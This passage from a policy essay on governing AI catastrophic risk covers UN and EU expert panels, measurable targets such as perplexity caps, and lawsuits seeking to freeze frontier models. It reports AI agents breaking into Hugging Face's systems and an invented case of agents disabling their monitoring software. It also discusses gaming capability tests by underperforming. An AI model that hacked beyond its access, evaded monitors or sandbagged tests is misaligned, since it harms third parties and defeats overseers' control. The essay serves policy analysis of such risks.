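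The UN panel has a firmer basis. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its members serve three-year terms and present a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments discuss the report at an annual meeting. The panel may not examine military AI, and it has no power to demand records from companies. In the session that begins in September 2027, before the first members finish their terms, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel.

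In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a warning about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It concluded that stopping this incident did not mean people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

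The United States, where OpenAI is based, had already objected to the panel. An American representative quoted by the Inquirer said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. The Secretary-General said the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

Closer ties to governments might have made the panel harder to dismiss. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts it with the UN's climate panel, which has governments approve its summaries before publication. This approval gives governments some responsibility for the findings, but a full cycle of climate reports takes six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI.

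The EU's panel is the closest of the four to the invented committee, because it reports to an office that can act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert from the panel allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to demand documents from a developer, test the model and request changes. The office has two weeks to decide whether to do any of this, starting once the panel has supplied any further information the office requests. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the 2025 regulation does not expressly require it to explain why.

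The panel also depends on the institution it advises. The Commission appoints the experts for renewable two-year terms, and the AI Office helps run their secretariat. A third of the panel can ask for a company's documents, but the office may refuse, though here it must give reasons. The Commission was also slow to appoint the panel. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until the Commission gained full investigative powers. It appointed the members in June 2026, two months before that year ended.

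The American law, passed in 2022, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the disaster relief agency, to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. They had to report to four congressional committees by December 2023. The research organisation RAND (2024) did the work at their agencies' request and treated AI as one of six threats, alongside others such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes. The assessment appeared in autumn 2024, about ten months late. The next is not due until December 2033, and the law's sections on the assessment do not require the president or Congress to respond.

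The sponsors had wanted an earlier version, which would have created a standing committee of senior officials within 90 days and required the president to develop a strategy based on its recommendations, according to the Congressional Budget Office's summary, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The sections on the assessment contain neither requirement. FEMA, which shares the duty to report, also has an uncertain future because President Trump called for dissolving it in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026).

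### A commissioner with a wider remit

A government could instead give the job to a future-generations commissioner. The Welsh commissioner has called for a pause on AI data centres but cannot demand test results from a developer or a reply from the UK government, because the Welsh Act covers only public bodies in Wales. A commissioner for AI risk would need powers over companies that no existing office of this kind has had.

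Finland's parliament has a permanent Committee for the Future, made up of MPs, and the government sends parliament a report on long-term issues once each term. MPs are less expert than a specialist panel, but they can press a minister from their own party and vote on any resulting law.

A general office would probably neglect AI risk. An office that takes complaints, as Hungary's ombudsman did, will receive more about existing problems, such as factory noise, than about a catastrophe that has not happened. Stix also argues that a body focused on one subject quickly becomes expert in it, while one with a broad remit has to spend time seeking outside help. This argument is also untested, but it is hard to dispute for work as technical as examining an unreleased model.

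The specialised committee's weakness is that few groups would defend it. Environmental groups, health charities and Welsh-language campaigners all have some reason to defend the Welsh office, whereas an AI committee might have the support of only safety researchers and a few worried banks. Half of the eight offices that Rose compared were still active, so Stix is somewhat too pessimistic in warning that most attempts to create future-generations commissioners failed after a short time. But none of the surviving offices had to investigate some of the richest companies in the world. The best compromise may be a specialised committee that sends its warnings to a parliamentary committee like Finland's, so that MPs from several parties have a stake in its work.

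### Would governments ignore the advice?

Britain's climate committee has had more influence over the size of carbon budgets than over how to meet them. One likely reason is that ministers need a number because they must set each budget by a fixed date, whereas they can put off decisions about home heating for years. Advice on AI would therefore carry more weight if it arrived before a decision that the government could not avoid. For example, Parliament could refuse to consider the yearly budget for AI testing until ministers had answered the AI committee's report.

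Ideas can also influence governments that have no duty to respond to them. Wallsten's example is RAND, whose researchers advised the United States on nuclear strategy from the 1940s. Over about fifteen years, they and their colleagues developed concepts such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wallsten credits these concepts with making nuclear agreements possible, but concedes that they might have emerged without RAND.

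Wallsten wants a similar institute for AI, with about fourteen scholars, $12 million a year and an endowment that the donor cannot take back. A new president could not cut its budget. The institute would study companies and governments without seeing inside any model. It could investigate whether safety policies change what companies do, but could not have discovered the monitoring failure in the invented example. Independence from government would not fully protect it. Oxford University closed its influential Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although it still had funding.

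### Advice based on secret evidence

Much of the evidence on AI risk is secret, because companies protect their designs, attackers could copy a successful attack if it were published, and intelligence agencies classify their tests. A committee needs to see this material to give good advice, but it may then be unable to explain its conclusions. Under the EU's rules, only the expert leading a task and two colleagues may read a company's documents. The panel's opinions are public, except for parts that would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

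But a public warning can leave out a lot and still be useful. In the invented case, people need to know that agents disabled their monitoring, how often they did so and what would prevent it. The method they used could go in a closed annex for ministers and a few MPs with security clearance. The UN panel published useful conclusions about the Hugging Face incident without access to secret records, although it probably could not have if the companies had kept the incident quiet.

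The committee itself should decide what to leave out of the published version, which should mark every cut, because ministers could use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. Ministers should be able to ask a judge to block a particular passage. If a prime minister then claimed that secret evidence contradicted the warning, the MPs who had read the annex could say whether they agreed. This arrangement would work less well for tests by intelligence agencies, which could refuse to share their results with the committee.

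## Binding targets and enforceable legal duties for AI risk

A prime minister can reject a committee's warning in a speech, but would find it harder to ignore a court order or a numerical target set in statute. Carbon budgets and China's plans depend on quantities that officials can count, and lawmakers would have to choose such quantities before they could set similar targets for AI.

### What a target could measure

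| Measure | What it tracks | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing operations used to build a model | The developer and the data centre's owner | Stop just below the limit | Quickly, as training becomes more efficient |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can help with specific harmful tasks | Testers with access to the model | Train the model to do badly on the test | Within a few years |
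| Incident counts | Accidents and near misses that someone noticed | Mostly the developer | Search less, or define incidents narrowly | Slowly |
| Safety spending | Effort | Auditors with access to the accounts | Relabel other work as safety | Slowly |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | The developer, or auditors with the raw model | Make the model predict worse without making it less able | Quickly since early 2026 |

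Compute is the easiest of these to count. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the proposed FINRA for AI would use the same figure. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than that. A company that trained only models like these would never reach the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, in five years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about 3% of the compute.

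Tests of dangerous capabilities measure something closer to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeeded alone and 30% succeeded with the model, a law that allowed a gain of at most 15 percentage points would block the model. However, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect.

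Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam published in 2020, the best model at first scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores cannot legitimately go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a similar problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for recursive self-improvement are also getting harder to measure.

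A cap on incidents would punish companies for looking for them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against leading developers, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July break-in at Hugging Face. It also alleges that developers were then reported to be investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. Some of that rise must come from developers searching for such events.

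A minimum for safety spending would encourage companies to relabel other work as safety work. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety but also makes the product easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced the same difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which work a limit on compute for improving AI should cover. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies disguise capabilities research as something else.

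### OpenAI's case for perplexity

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict text. Later stages, especially reinforcement learning, reward it for good answers and teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining alone. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

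Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text the model has not seen, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that a simple process produces most of a model's intelligence, and that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quoted the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until they reached a specific milestone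 in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expected models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have transformative new abilities, but did not know which. He also expected models to become more aware of being tested, which would make capability tests less reliable.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt it competitively. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that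 they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A particular limit could still become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Developers would have taken more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best model's loss, but would need about four months at the new rate.

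### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of its models on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Faisal reports that Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

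| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain, so Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. He also fears that a cap would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

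OpenAI's longer record supports him. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. But Kaplan's figures count mainly against a limit on perplexity alone, and Pachocki wanted other measurements too. A cap might also slow progress considerably without stopping it. Ivanov examined 19 models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year on the public version of the index, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

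Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to have entered Pachocki's danger zone even though it predicts the passage no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, as long as both companies used the same text.

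Deliberate cheating is a harder problem, because a legal limit gives a developer a reason to make its model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

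Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, but they warn that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap stopped companies from using them. If someone then lifted the cap, AI ability could jump almost to where it would have been without it. A change of leader is therefore more dangerous for an AI cap than for a carbon budget, because repealing a carbon budget lets emissions rise from that point on, while repealing an AI cap might release several years of accumulated progress at once.

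Kaplan wants three measures instead of a single cap: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would cover progress that perplexity misses, but outsiders would struggle to check it. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index are internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Kaplan therefore proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies. Without them, a government that adopted either company's measure could not verify the numbers it was enforcing.

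### Results and procedures

A carbon budget requires a result and lets ministers choose how to achieve it. The result people want from AI policy is no catastrophe, but a careless government could meet that target for ten years by luck.

A law can instead require ministers to take particular steps, such as testing every frontier model before its release, keeping a plan for dealing with a system that escapes control, and rehearsing that plan each year. Such procedural duties suit a risk that nobody can measure, because an auditor can check a rehearsal without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Even China's planners could make such a duty binding on a ministry.

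Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule of this kind for companies. After training a model that advances the frontier, they would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An inspector could verify compliance by checking dates, once everyone agreed which models advance the frontier.

Officials and companies can comply with procedural duties without reducing risk. A test accomplishes little if a developer may fail it and carry on, so the law should attach a consequence to the result. For example, it could forbid a company to use agents internally until testers were 95% confident that the agents disable their monitoring software in fewer than 1% of runs. That would take about 300 runs without a failure. Somebody would still have to choose the 1% threshold, and it covers only one route to disaster. But the threshold only determines when a precaution applies,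 so a poor choice does less harm than it would if the government treated the number as a measure of safety.

### When a rule outlasts the facts

When legislators make a rule hard for the next leader to repeal, they also make it hard to correct, even if it becomes outdated as quickly as the 10²⁶ compute threshold did.

One remedy is to require Parliament to vote on the thresholds every two years, with the old ones remaining in force until it agrees on new ones. Opponents would then gain nothing by delaying the vote, whereas delay would help them if the law expired. Two years may still be too long when a limit can become obsolete in four months.

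Rules can be updated faster if the legislature delegates the job to a regulator. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European Commission change that figure without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. But a leader hostile to the rule could use the same power to loosen it quietly, much as China changed its measure of carbon intensity after the fact. A law could let the regulator tighten a threshold alone but require a vote in the legislature to loosen it. It could also require the regulator to publish the old measure alongside the new one for a few years, so that outsiders could see what had changed.

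### Could a court enforce a duty on the state?

European claimants could base a case on the right to life. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned officials of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must regulate dangerous activities, both public and private, and that Turkey had violated the right to life. Claimants could argue that developing frontier AI is a dangerous activity in the same sense. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires governments that join to manage the technology's risks to human rights, but it does not let individuals sue in that court.

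Americans have fewer legal grounds for demanding protection, because the US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from private harm. A statute can create that duty. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the court ruled that a reluctant administration could refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars only for reasons the Clean Air Act allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency did not formally find that the gases endangered the public until 2009, after a new president had taken office.

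Claimants must first establish standing, the right to bring the case. If AI could kill people within a few years, claimants can sue over the risk to their own lives and need not represent people not yet born. But the danger threatens everybody, so no claimant has a special grievance. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in the Swiss climate case by letting an association sue. Its reasons were partly specific to climate change, so judges would have to extend them to AI.

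AI claimants would have a harder case to prove than those in the Dutch climate case, where the state accepted the science and governments had endorsed a range of targets. Claimants could cite developers' warnings and the UN panel's findings about the July break-in to prove that ministers knew of a danger. But to prove that the danger is real and immediate, they would have to persuade judges to choose between experts who disagree. A government that stopped testing models, or kept the results secret, would leave claimants with even less evidence, which is a good reason to make testing and publication part of the duty.

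The remedy would probably be procedural too. Judges cannot sensibly order a government to reduce the chance of a catastrophe to a given figure, but they could order it to test models, publish the results and pass rules by a deadline. A hostile leader could respond with weak rules and claim to have complied, as Switzerland did. Courts could also be too slow, since the Dutch case took more than four years from the first judgment to the last and an AI danger could arrive sooner. A statute could give a court 30 days to decide a narrow question, such as whether ministers had carried out a required test.

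### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the groups call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

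The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks for investors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so Anthropic's statement is better evidence that it knew of the danger than that the danger is likely.

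The case is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have already lost money or property because of the practice, so the groups' fear that everyone could die is not enough. Their claims about hacking by AI agents have an obvious legal basis, since hacking is a crime, but their claim that superintelligence research is itself unlawful is much more novel. An order to stop would be simpler than the climate plan that American judges declined to supervise in *Juliana*, but the judge would still have to decide what counts as a new model and when the freeze should end.

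Even if the groups won, the order would bind only the companies they sued. An enforceable duty on the state would require the government to deal with every developer in its territory, including those founded later, and it would bind each new leader. The lawsuit does not depend on who is president, which is an advantage while Donald Trump encourages AI companies to police themselves. Congress, which the Democrats won back in November's midterm elections, has more power over the case. It could make the lawsuit unnecessary by regulating the companies itself, or end it by overriding the California law.
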